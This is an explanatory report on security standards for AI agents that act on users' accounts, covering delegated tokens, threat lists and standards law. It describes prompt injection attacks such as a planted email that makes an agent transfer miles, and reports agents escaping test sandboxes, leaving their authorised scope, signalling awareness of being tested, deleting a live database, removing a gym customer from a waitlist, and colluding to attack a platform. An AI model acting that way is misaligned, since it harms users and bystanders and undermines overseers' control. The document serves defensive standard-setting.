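# Security standards for AI agents that act on users' accounts, and their alignment with international standards bodies

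## What it means for an agent to act on a user's account, and what a standard can require

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools in pursuit of a goal, with little or no step-by-step instruction. An agent can buy a plane ticket, for example, while a chatbot can only tell someone which flights are available. To do that, the agent normally needs account access, which is the ability to read from or act in an account the user holds with a service. That service, such as a bank, airline or mail provider, is called the relying service. It receives the agent's request and must decide whether to honour it. Security standards for such agents are written requirements for how they get access, what they may do with it, and who checks them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and FIDO, an industry body for login technology, are among the organisations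 working on these standards.

Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. According to Business Standard's *Why AI agents need an identity layer to act safely*, Muse can open a browser, fill in forms, book travel and pay with a one-time card that hides the user's real card details. Within weeks Amazon blocked it, complaining that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta disputes the security concerns and says Muse cannot see passwords. Whether or not Muse stores credentials, its users had agreed to it and Amazon had not, and most of the hard questions about standards arise from that difference.

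### How an agent works

The model in an AI agent only produces output, mostly text. The software around it, called scaffolding or a harness, turns that output into actions. The scaffolding gives the model the user's goal and a list of tools with short descriptions, such as tools for searching the mailbox, opening a web page, filling in a form or making a payment. The model outputs a request to use one of them. The scaffolding runs the tool and returns to the model the result, such as an email, a web page or an error message. This repeats until the job is done or something stops it.

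Agents are hard to write a standard for because nobody sets out their sequence of actions beforehand. A script that books a train every Monday follows the same steps each time, but an agent that hits an obstacle may try another approach, including one its user never thought of. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes agents that called a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder.

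US officials define agents in much the same way. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, defines "SI agents" as systems that receive information from an environment and autonomously execute actions towards a specified goal, typically a model plus scaffolding with tools for "a range of discretionary actions". US federal documents say "super intelligence (SI)" instead of "AI" because of an order President Trump issued to the executive branch on 29 September 2026. The order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the existing statutory meaning of "artificial intelligence". Older documents need not change, and agencies still mix the two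 terms (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so anyone searching federal guidance should try both.

### A 600-euro trip

Suppose a user has a meeting in Lisbon and wants a travel agent program to book her flight. She lets the program read her mail and calendar, log in to her airline account, and spend up to 600 euros on one trip within 24 hours. The program finds the meeting in her calendar and the hotel confirmation in her mail, compares fares on the airline's site, and buys a ticket for 410 euros with the card stored in her airline profile.

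If those limits (one trip, 600 euros, 24 hours) exist only in the instructions she typed, nothing but the model's own behaviour prevents the agent from buying a 2,000-euro fare.

In November 2026 United Airlines said it would bar third-party AI agents from booking for travellers because, it said, shared credentials expose sensitive information and the tools may cause unintended purchases, account changes or use of frequent-flyer miles. Security may not be its only motive. In CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt said that United does not want another intermediary between itself and its customers, and that flight searches cost airlines money. Southwest, by contrast, opened its flight inventory to ChatGPT users.

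Access to the mailbox is probably the most dangerous part of the travel agent's mandate, even though reading mail sounds milder than spending money. The model receives both its user's instructions and a stranger's email as text, and cannot reliably tell which words carry the user's authority. This leaves it open to prompt injection, in which text placed in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose an email that looks like an airline notice says that to keep a booking, the user must transfer 40,000 miles to another account. The agent logs in and transfers them, using access the attacker never had. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it has been tricked into using its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The airline's systems have worked correctly, since the login was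 genuine and the request well formed.

NIST, NSA and CISA count an action that results from prompt injection as *instructed*, because an adversary directed it, so they do not treat it as the primary cause of what they call an SI control incident. That makes sense for their purpose, which is to address agents that go astray on their own during training and evaluation. But if a drafter copied the definition into a reporting duty for consumer agents, the duty would not cover prompt injection attacks such as the theft of the miles.

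### What the airline can see

The way an agent gets into an account determines what the relying service can know about it.

The quickest way to give an agent access to an account is for the user to share her password or let the agent work in a browser where she has already logged in. To the airline, the agent's actions then appear to be hers. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo call credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts", because it breaks the link between an act and whoever performed it. They add that in consumer settings a company may struggle to tell an agent from a human.

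Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) reports figures from the security vendor Cequence that show how hard that is in practice. In September, one day after a big consumer platform released a personal agent, a large telecoms carrier began to receive a new kind of automated traffic on its sites. Within three weeks it grew from roughly 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. It signed in, completed multi-factor authentication (the second check after the password), reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts, all while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser. A browser update exposed it, because the carrier's human customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, while the share of this traffic using it went from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours, as one would expect if a single operator were updating its own machines.

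The name that traffic uses is no better as evidence. In one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from traffic using the name of a popular consumer agent. All of them targeted the sign-in page and failed. The traffic came from attackers trying stolen passwords in bulk. Cequence has an interest in making detection look difficult, but that does not easily explain the browser-update detail.

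If the travel agent holds a password, the 600-euro and 24-hour limits exist only on the agent's side. The airline receives a valid login, which gives access to the stored card and the miles and still works next week. TechRadar's *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you* describes a newer variant that fixes part of this. A password manager fills in the credentials after the user approves the login on a trusted device, so the agent never sees the password. The agent proves its identity to 1Password with its own digital key, but nothing in the scheme, as TechRadar describes it, proves that identity to the airline.

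Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) recounts that a senior bank official told Axios that banks also have difficulty telling one agent from another, and an agent the customer authorised from one that has gone rogue. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, objected to the alarm, saying that most of these cases were customers sharing credentials with agents of their choice, which may violate a bank's terms but is not a cyberattack. The distinction is fair, but a bank cannot make it from a login record.

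A long-lived key is a credential separate from the password. Services issue such keys so that other programs can call their interface (the API) without going through the website. The key identifies the account and indicates that software is calling, but it does not identify who is using it. NIST points out that anyone who obtains a static key can use it, that such keys give broad access to whatever the interface offers, and that people leave them in configuration files and logs. In the travel example, the agent would most likely use a key for the mailbox, and anyone who obtained that key could get into the user's mail until somebody noticed the leak and revoked it.

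Delegation is the alternative: the user grants the agent limited authority, and the service keeps a record that separates the agent's acts from her own. She approves the request with the airline, which issues the agent an access token, a digital credential that specifies what its holder may do, where and until when. The airline can then see that the agent is acting for this customer, may book a flight, and loses its access at noon tomorrow. It can refuse the transfer of miles without knowing anything about the email. Tokens do not guarantee this control, since many carry only coarse permissions, such as "may book flights" rather than "may spend 600 euros once". A delegated token also needs the airline's cooperation, whereas a user can type in a password without it, which largely explains why passwords persist. Fisher and Galluzzo conclude that the secure method will also have to be the easy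 one for consumers.

This limits what a requirement can achieve. An airline that sees only a valid login cannot comply with "The service shall enforce the user's spending limit", so a standard containing that sentence must also either forbid shared passwords or place the duty on the agent's maker instead.

### Laws, standards and the documents in between

A law applies to agents even if it was written without them in mind. US air travel rules require a person to confirm at check-in that the luggage contains nothing prohibited, and United argues that an agent giving this confirmation for a passenger could break them. If United is right, an AI agent may buy the ticket but must leave check-in to the user.

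A regulation is a binding government rule. Trade law uses the narrower term "technical regulation" for a mandatory measure on a product's characteristics or how it is produced. A standard can set the same requirements, but compliance is voluntary. The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, a US Commerce Department explainer, makes this distinction, following the World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on the subject. The same text can therefore be a standard in one country and a technical regulation in another.

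Both kinds of document can set design requirements, such as "The agent shall use this token format", or performance requirements, such as "The agent shall not spend more than the user's limit, whatever it reads". The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* directs governments to prefer performance requirements wherever appropriate. This preference seems sound for agents, since token formats will probably change sooner than the need to limit spending. But someone must then work out how to test that an agent stays within the limit whatever it reads.

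Official guidance comes from a government but is not binding. The ten key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, for example, are explicitly voluntary. An industry protocol sets the format programs use to communicate, and need not specify what they should be allowed to do. The best-known example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to connect to outside tools and data. The broker Charles Schwab plans to let outside agents retrieve balances over MCP but not move money. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that this restriction would come from the permissions Schwab applies. MCP could also carry a transfer, so support for it does not show that a system is secure.

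Contracts are one way a voluntary standard can become binding. United is writing its ban into its booking, ticketing and distribution policies, which extends the ban to travel agencies and aggregators, according to The Paypers' *United Airlines restricts AI agents over security risks*. An airline could use the same policies to admit only agents that meet a named standard, which would make that standard compulsory for anyone who wanted to sell its seats.

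Procurement works similarly, with the state as the customer. A July 2025 executive order directs agency heads to buy only language models that adhere to a set of "Unbiased AI Principles" (summarised in White House, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). Only companies that sell to the government have to meet these principles, but they may well not want to maintain a second version for everybody else.

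The most formal route is citation in law, where a legislature or regulator writes all or part of a standard into a binding rule. A WTO agreement commits members to something close to this. When they need a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, they must use it as a basis unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate. If a regulation follows the international standard and serves a recognised aim such as safety or national security, it is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though other members can rebut this. The agreement covers products, and an agent that runs as an online service is not obviously a product, so it is safer to treat these provisions as a model for agent rules than to assume that they apply.

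### Evidence, and whose evidence counts

A requirement is of little use if nobody can tell whether an agent meets it. Assurance is evidence, such as test results, design documents or a year of transaction records, that justifies confidence that a system meets stated requirements. Conformity assessment is the more formal process of testing, auditing or certifying against a stated standard. The International Trade Administration's list of its forms includes laboratory testing, certification, audits of a manufacturer's quality system and a supplier's own declaration. It also includes accreditation, the vetting of the bodies that do the testing and certifying.

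For the travel agent, a supplier's declaration might be one signed page stating that the program respects spending limits. A laboratory might run the agent through a thousand bookings, some with hostile emails planted in the mailbox, and count how often it overspends. Even the laboratory's result is weaker evidence than a test of a kettle would be, because agents are nondeterministic, so the same request can lead to different actions, and the maker may replace the underlying model after the test.

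A maker that sells the program in several countries may have to repeat this process for each one. Harmonisation means making different countries' requirements the same or equivalent. Mutual recognition is an agreement to accept each other's test results or certificates, whether or not the underlying rules are the same. People often confuse the two, but either can exist without the other.

If Canada and Japan both require an agent to stop at its user's spending limit, their rules are harmonised. But if each country insists on its own laboratory, the agent's maker still pays for two sets of tests. Suppose instead that Canada requires a hard limit in the token and Japan requires a confirmation on the user's phone. Under mutual recognition, a Canadian laboratory could test the agent against the Japanese rule, and Japan would accept the certificate. The maker would still have to meet both rules,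 but could use one laboratory.

The WTO agreement provides for both, and for a step between them. Under that step, a country should consider accepting another's regulation as equivalent to its own, even where the text differs, if it is satisfied that the foreign rule achieves the same aim. In the example, Japan would then let in a program that met only the Canadian rule. That takes more trust than accepting a laboratory's report, because Japan would be relying on Canada's judgement of what is safe as well as on its testing.

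In EU law, the confusingly similar term "harmonised standard" means a European standard that a standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support EU legislation. Once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who complies with the standard is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers.

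## Listing the ways account access goes wrong

Somebody has to decide what a requirement should prevent before a laboratory can test it or two countries can harmonise it. Security engineers do this with a threat list. A usable entry describes a concrete sequence of events, names a party that could have stopped it, and leads to a requirement that the party do so. For example, "An email makes the agent transfer 40,000 miles, and the airline accepts because the login is valid" identifies the airline as a party that could have stopped the transfer, and shows that the agent had a permission it never needed. "Agents may behave unpredictably" is true but too vague to comply with.

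A drafter can find most entries by going through everything the Lisbon travel agent can access (mailbox, calendar, airline login, stored card, and miles). For each, the drafter asks what happens if a stranger obtains that access, if the agent has more access than the trip requires, if someone else manipulates the agent, and if the agent does harm without being manipulated.

Two published lists help to catch gaps. The first is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which CISA, the NSA and the cyber agencies of Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). According to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it was the first guidance from these countries specifically on agentic AI. The second is *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), from OWASP, a non-profit community that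 catalogues software security risks. Most of its ten entries include an incident.

### Credentials and permissions

Suppose the user gives the travel agent her airline password, and a week later someone swaps her ticket for a more expensive one. The airline can't tell from its log whether the change was made by her, the agent, or a thief who got the password from the agent's maker. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) calls credential sharing the most pressing threat to agent systems today, ahead of any new technical exploit. It reports that AI assistants at private equity firms log in to email and document stores with partners' credentials, and that insurers' agents decide claims under human adjusters' logins. The Foundation has an interest in ranking this problem high, because it writes the login standards that would replace these passwords, but its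 examples are hard to dismiss.

The standard should therefore state that an agent shall use its own credential, verifiably linked to the software and to the person it acts for. If the airline offers only a password box, the agent has no compliant way to log in, so the standard must also either require the airline to provide one or accept that agents will not have access.

An attacker can use a stolen token for as long as it works. Members of the Foundation's group have seen companies store tokens with four-month lifetimes for agents to use, and they want most agent tokens to expire within minutes. The Lisbon mandate runs for 24 hours, so an agent with such short-lived tokens would have to renew them many times, and the airline could refuse the next renewal once the user changed her mind. In the joint guidance, which the Australian Signals Directorate publishes in full, the agencies attribute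 theft to keys that are static, shared between agents or poorly protected. Standards drafters can prohibit each of these practices in terms that an auditor can check.

An agent can have excessive permissions without anyone stealing credentials. The travel agent needs one hotel confirmation but gets access to the whole mailbox, including the password-reset emails for the user's other accounts. The agencies give the examples of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In a longer scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only on the day it deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's power to alter contracts and approve payments.

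Least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task needs and only for as long as it needs it, addresses the first half of that story. The second half calls for a check at every request, because a service that checks only at start-up will keep accepting a permission that is no longer valid. OWASP adds the principle of least agency, which the security vendor Aikido summarises as granting only the minimum autonomy a task requires. Even if least privilege lets the travel agent buy one ticket, least agency might limit it to holding the fare until the user confirms.

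### Instructions from the wrong person

The email about the miles is an example of prompt injection. A real example is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes it as proof that an attacker could extract data without the victim clicking anything. Researchers demonstrated the flaw, so it is evidence of a route into accounts rather than of a known theft.

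A standard can require the agent to ignore instructions in the content it retrieves, though a tester can only measure compliance as a success rate. The standard can also require that a token for booking flights not permit transferring miles, which an inspector can verify by attempting one transfer.

The confused deputy problem overlaps with prompt injection but does not depend on hidden text. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives an agent wide write access so that it can install software patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow that. The same could happen in the travel example if an employer ran one booking agent for the whole office. A colleague who is only allowed to ask when the user lands could ask the agent to cancel the user's return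 flight. The request would arrive through the proper channel in ordinary words, so a filter for malicious text would find nothing. The agent, or preferably the airline, must therefore check the rights of the person asking as well as those of the agent.

### Harm without an attacker

Suppose an agent is told to book a flight for under 600 euros, but no such fare exists. It stays within the limit as written by spending 40,000 of the user's miles on a ticket that costs zero euros.

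Something close to this happened in Australia in August 2026. An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permits, and removed another customer from a waiting list. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the user had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not undo it. The removed customer had never agreed to deal with an agent, so a standard that protects only the agent's user would miss the main harm in this case. A year earlier, the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. OWASP uses this as its example of what it calls a rogue agent.

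There is little public evidence beyond such cases. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported agent-related incidents in the previous year, but a security vendor commissioned the survey, and the figure does not distinguish serious incidents, such as leaked passwords, from minor ones.

Laboratory tests give more detail on when agents overstep. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests by the AI company Anthropic in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping a deliberately weak sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than its predecessors that it suspected it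 was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, reports that Beam never left its authorised scope in five runs of a simulated security exercise that it could solve within that scope. When the only solution lay outside the scope, Beam left it in four runs out of five. Five runs are too few to establish the exact rate, but the pattern suggests that a test should include tasks the agent cannot complete legitimately. For the travel agent, a standard could require it to stop and report when it finds no flight within its limits, and a tester could then offer it only flights that cost 700 euros.

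Errors can also spread between agents. The travel agent asks a hotel's agent for the check-in date, the hotel's agent gives a date that is a week off, and the travel agent buys a ticket for the wrong week. An expenses agent then files the receipt. The agencies describe a similar cascade, in which agents pass on vague subtasks and later ones accept invented results as true. They add that fragmented logs make it hard to tell which component caused the mistake. The OpenID Foundation's group says that after a request has passed through four parties, the final service may see only the name of the last agent.

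An agent shall therefore check any value that triggers a payment against its original source, which here is the hotel's confirmation. Each handover shall also record who started the task and pass on no more authority than the sender held.

### What the official and community lists leave out

The joint guidance groups risks into five areas, and the OWASP list has ten numbered entries. They correspond roughly to the failures above as follows.

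| Failure | Joint guidance, risk area | OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials | Privilege, in part | Identity and privilege abuse, in part |
| Stolen tokens | Privilege | Identity and privilege abuse |
| Excessive permissions | Privilege; design and configuration | Tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse |
| Prompt injection | Behaviour | Agent goal hijack; memory and context poisoning |
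| Confused deputy | Privilege | Tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse |
| Harm with no attacker | Behaviour | Rogue agents |
| Errors between agents | Structural | Insecure communication between agents; cascading failures |
| Nobody can establish who did what | Accountability | No entry of its own |

OWASP's remaining entries cover compromised third-party components, unexpected code execution and agents that persuade people to approve something harmful. The agencies discuss components and code at length, but their guidance has no heading for persuasion. Persuasion matters for any standard that relies on approval prompts, which tired users may accept even without being persuaded. The agencies rank accountability equally with their other areas, and without it a bank cannot resolve a disputed payment. They also refer readers to OWASP for threat modelling, so a drafter can use both lists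 together.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate OWASP's entry on rogue agents with misalignment and self-directed action, while the login company Auth0 summarises it as "compromised agents" that deviate from their intended scope. The gym assistant falls outside the entry under Auth0's reading, since nobody had compromised it.

Both address organisations that build or run agents, and their larger omission is that neither has an entry for a business, such as an airline or gym, that receives requests from somebody else's agent. The Australian agency's August notice begins to fill this gap by urging online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly, because agents may find and exploit weaknesses quickly. The joint guidance also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Reading a private mailbox and spending from a stored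 card hardly qualify, so a standard for account access mostly has to cover tasks outside the agencies' advice.

### How often planted instructions work now

In tests published in 2026, the success rate of prompt injection ranges from zero to nearly 80%, depending on the model, the setting and how long the attacker keeps trying. Older figures are a poor guide to today's models, but they show how much results depend on the attacks used. In tests that US and UK government institutes reported in 2025, known attacks hijacked an agent 11% of the time, while new attacks written for that agent succeeded 81% of the time.

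That is the reason for contests with human attackers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a contest that the security firm Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each attempt, they saw a paused conversation in which an agent was about to read an email, a web page or a file, and they wrote part of its content. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

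Contestants knew which action they had to trigger, which real attackers seldom do, so the researchers regard these rates as an upper bound for a single turn. But the rates also include every trial run that contestants made, which lowers them. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and successful attacks on every model accumulated at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that call tools, the type closest to the travel agent, than against coding agents (4.8% against 2.5%).

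Models have improved since. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives results from a later Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 20.0% of the time with 15 attempts. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the external benchmark.

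Open-weight models, which anyone can download and build into a travel agent, vary much more. Reflection planted one fixed message, written to look as if it came from the user, in material that 11 such models read. The attack never succeeded against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but it succeeded against Inkling 1T 43% of the time in one set of tasks and 45% in another. Reflection did not adapt the message to each model, so the higher figures show what an attacker could achieve with little effort.

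The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. The coding result alone would therefore be the wrong one for a maker to quote for an agent that clicks through airline websites. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) found that each of eight leading models failed most of 147 hostile workplace scenarios. Cohen and Simon Segal work for Alice, which sells AI security, so their result calls for caution, but it is still a reason not to assume that low attack success rates elsewhere carry over to office work.

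### Whether defences inside the model are enough

In March 2026 more than 80 companies, associations and researchers answered NIST's request for information on securing AI agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed the filings for the Technology Policy Institute in *Securing AI Agent Systems* and found that most filers wanted NIST to extend its existing security frameworks instead of building a new one. Many wanted agents to have their own identities and narrowly limited credentials, with more human oversight when the stakes are higher. Anthropic and Microsoft both noted that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, as in the gym example. Trade associations wanted all of these measures to remain voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that "voluntary" will mean much in practice, since courts, insurers and government buyers tend to adopt published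 NIST standards as benchmarks.

The filers also broadly agreed that prompt injection is the leading threat and that a model's own resistance to it is not an adequate control. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike asked for at least one layer outside the model that enforces fixed rules. Elastic and CrowdStrike sell security software, so the claim is worth checking against the data.

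Defences inside the model help a great deal. Reflection added a few sentences to the agent's standing instructions, telling it to treat retrieved content as data, and the fixed attack's success rate on Inkling 1T dropped from 43% to 1.1%. The same text reduced attack success on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B only from 33% to 5%. A standard that ignored the model would give up an improvement that takes very little effort.

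This is much less reassuring against determined attackers. Beam, Reflection's own model, fell for the fixed message about 3% of the time even without the extra instructions. Gray Swan then tested it with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely worked, but across several categories of attack, including planted instructions, a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios. An attacker can send as many emails as it likes, so the second result is the relevant one for a mailbox, and the filers are right on this point.

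Their case is weaker if they mean that any outer layer will do. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a browser succeeded 3.7% of the time without outer safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. But attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface reached a 57.1% success rate by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. The Space Lab describes one of the Opus 5 safeguards as a classifier that reviews risky actions. That classifier is another model making a judgement, so an attacker can try to fool it too. A rule in the airline's own system that this token cannot move miles applies whatever the email says.

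Even that rule has a limit, which gets little attention in Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary of the filings. Dziemian and colleagues designed their harmful actions to resemble the agent's normal work. In one scenario, a planted email makes an assistant mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Any useful mail permission allows that. Likewise, a planted notice could steer the travel agent to a bad 590-euro fare when a good one costs 410, and no spending cap or token would prevent it. Only the model's own resistance and the user's attention can prevent harm within the permitted range. A standard therefore needs fixed limits on what the agent can do, plus a maximum success rate for attacks that stay within those limits, with the number of attempts stated.

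## Giving the agent its own identity and limited credentials

The airline can enforce the user's limits only if it receives them in a form it can check. A delegated login sends them in an access token, which identifies the user, the agent acting for her and the permissions she granted.

### A delegated login, step by step

Most buttons that connect one online account to another rely on OAuth 2.0, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards, published in 2012. The maker of the travel agent first registers the program with the airline. After that, a login goes like this:

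1. The agent sends the user to the airline's own login page, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The user logs in there with her password and any second check. Neither passes through the agent.
3. The airline shows her the permissions by name, such as "search flights" and "book flights", and she approves or refuses.
4. The airline sends her back to the agent with a one-time code. The agent exchanges the code for an access token, and in doing so proves that it is the program that started the login.
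5. The agent attaches the token to each request. The airline checks its own signature on the token, whether the token is for this service, whether it has expired and whether it covers the requested action. Only then does it book the seat.

An agent that operates the user's own browser can defeat steps 2 and 3, because it can read what she types and press the approval button itself. One remedy is to move the approval to another device. In CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), a procedure standardised by the OpenID Foundation, the agent sends its request directly to the login service, which puts a prompt on the phone the user registered earlier. In *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 sources on identity for agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) doubt that such prompts can keep up with agents working at machine speed, though this hardly matters for one trip to Lisbon.

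Decoded into readable form, the airline's token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub":   "customer-20817",
  "act":   { "sub": "lisbon-travel-agent" },
  "aud":   "booking.airline.example",
  "scope": "flights.book",
  "exp":   "8 December 2026, 12:10"
}
```

The `sub` field (for "subject") identifies the user, and `act` identifies the agent acting for her. The `aud` field (for "audience") identifies the one service that should accept the token. The mail provider would reject it, so the agent needs a separate login for the mailbox. The `scope` field gives the permission, and `exp` gives the expiry time, which is a count of seconds in a real token. If the agent changed `flights.book` to `miles.transfer`, the airline's signature would no longer match.

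This access token lasts ten minutes, so the 24-hour mandate needs 144 of them. So that the user doesn't have to log in 144 times, the airline also issues a refresh token, which the agent exchanges for a new access token whenever the old one expires. The refresh token needs protection too. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says a refresh token stored beside the access token is effectively a long-lived secret.

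### Two names on every request

The `act` field comes from token exchange, an OAuth extension that the IETF finished in 2020. The agent presents its own credential together with the user's token, and the login service returns a new token that contains both identities. The extension also allows a token with only the user's identity, which recreates the problem of the shared password, so a standard should require both identities in the token.

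Under Thakker's rule, the identity an agent uses depends on whom it works for. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the business, so it runs under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels. An agent working for one person also has its own identity, but each request carries that person's identity too, and the agent may do only what both it and the person are allowed to do.

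That rule would stop the colleague who asked the office booking agent to cancel the user's return flight, but only if the booking system compares the two sets of rights. Token exchange gives the booking system the names but does not compare the rights.

### What a thief gains

How much a thief gains depends on the type of credential.

| What the thief copies | What it opens | For how long |
|---|---|---|
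| Airline password | The whole account, including card and miles, unless a second check stops the login | Until the user changes it |
| Static key | Everything the airline's interface offers for that account | Until somebody revokes it |
| Long-lived token with broad permissions | Whatever the permissions cover | Possibly months |
| The ten-minute token above | Flight bookings at one airline | Up to ten minutes |
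| The same token, tied to a key the thief lacks | Nothing | Not applicable |

A program can easily buy a ticket in ten minutes, so a short-lived credential reduces the damage from theft without preventing it. The first four rows all concern bearer credentials, which work for anyone who presents them. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which the IETF finished in 2023, ties the token to a key that only the agent holds. The agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps one private, and the airline puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every request, the agent uses its private key to sign a short note containing the web address, the type of request, the time and a one-time number. The airline checks the signature against the fingerprint, and a thief who has only the token cannot produce a valid signature.

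NIST describes DPoP as a defence against many token thefts, but it does not prevent all of them. If the agent stores its private key in the same folder as the token, a thief can copy both. A thief who controls the agent's machine can use the key without copying it.

Another approach is to keep the credential away from the agent entirely. A proxy, a separate program between the agent and the airline, attaches the credential to each request as it goes out. Thakker has seen this go wrong in several ways. A proxy that attaches credentials to any request the agent makes is itself a confused deputy. If all agents share one credential behind the proxy, they look the same in the logs. Putting the credential in a vault on the same machine as the agent only moves the secret.

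None of this affects the email about the miles, because nobody stole a credential in that attack.

Other agents may also steal credentials. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the research organisation METR investigated an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposed to work in isolation during a security evaluation, set up an unauthorised communication channel. Around 700 took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face after finding working credentials and sharing access information.

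An attacker who obtains a service's token-signing key can forge tokens instead of stealing them. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* reports that foreign attackers did this with a stolen commercial signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. On 15 September 2026, CISA and NIST issued final guidance for federal agencies and cloud providers on protecting tokens. After receiving nearly 250 public comments, they made the advice on protecting keys less prescriptive and more focused on security outcomes, and added brief considerations for AI. Drafters outside the United States can refer to this guidance for the airline's side of the exchange, where a standard for agents does not need to add anything new.

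### From "may book flights" to "600 euros, once"

The permission `flights.book` does not limit the price. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), another OAuth extension from 2023, replaces the single word with a structured description: one flight booking, at most 600 euros, before noon tomorrow, for this passenger. The user sees these details when she approves, and the airline can check each one.

The extension standardises the overall structure but lets each service define its own fields. One airline may write `max_price` and another `fare_limit`, and either limit may include or exclude taxes, so each industry needs an agreed set of fields.

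A limit of one booking is hard to enforce when the agent can renew its token. If every renewed token permits one booking of up to 600 euros, an agent that renews its token 144 times could buy 144 tickets without exceeding any token's limit. The airline therefore has to count bookings against the user's original consent. A standard can require this with wording such as "The service shall enforce the limit across all tokens issued under one consent", whereas "The token shall contain the spending limit" would not be enough.

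### Proving which program is calling

In step 4, the agent had to prove that it was the registered program. Many programs still do this with a long secret string that their maker stores on a server, which is another static key. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) removes the need for that secret. It treats the agent as a workload, meaning a particular program running on a particular machine.

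A companion program called SPIRE runs on each machine. When the agent requests an identity, SPIRE checks the requesting process against a list the operator registered, comparing details such as which system account started it and which exact software package it came from. If the details match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate. A rogue process on the same machine would not match, so it gets no certificate. Two programs with these certificates can verify each other and open an encrypted connection without a password.

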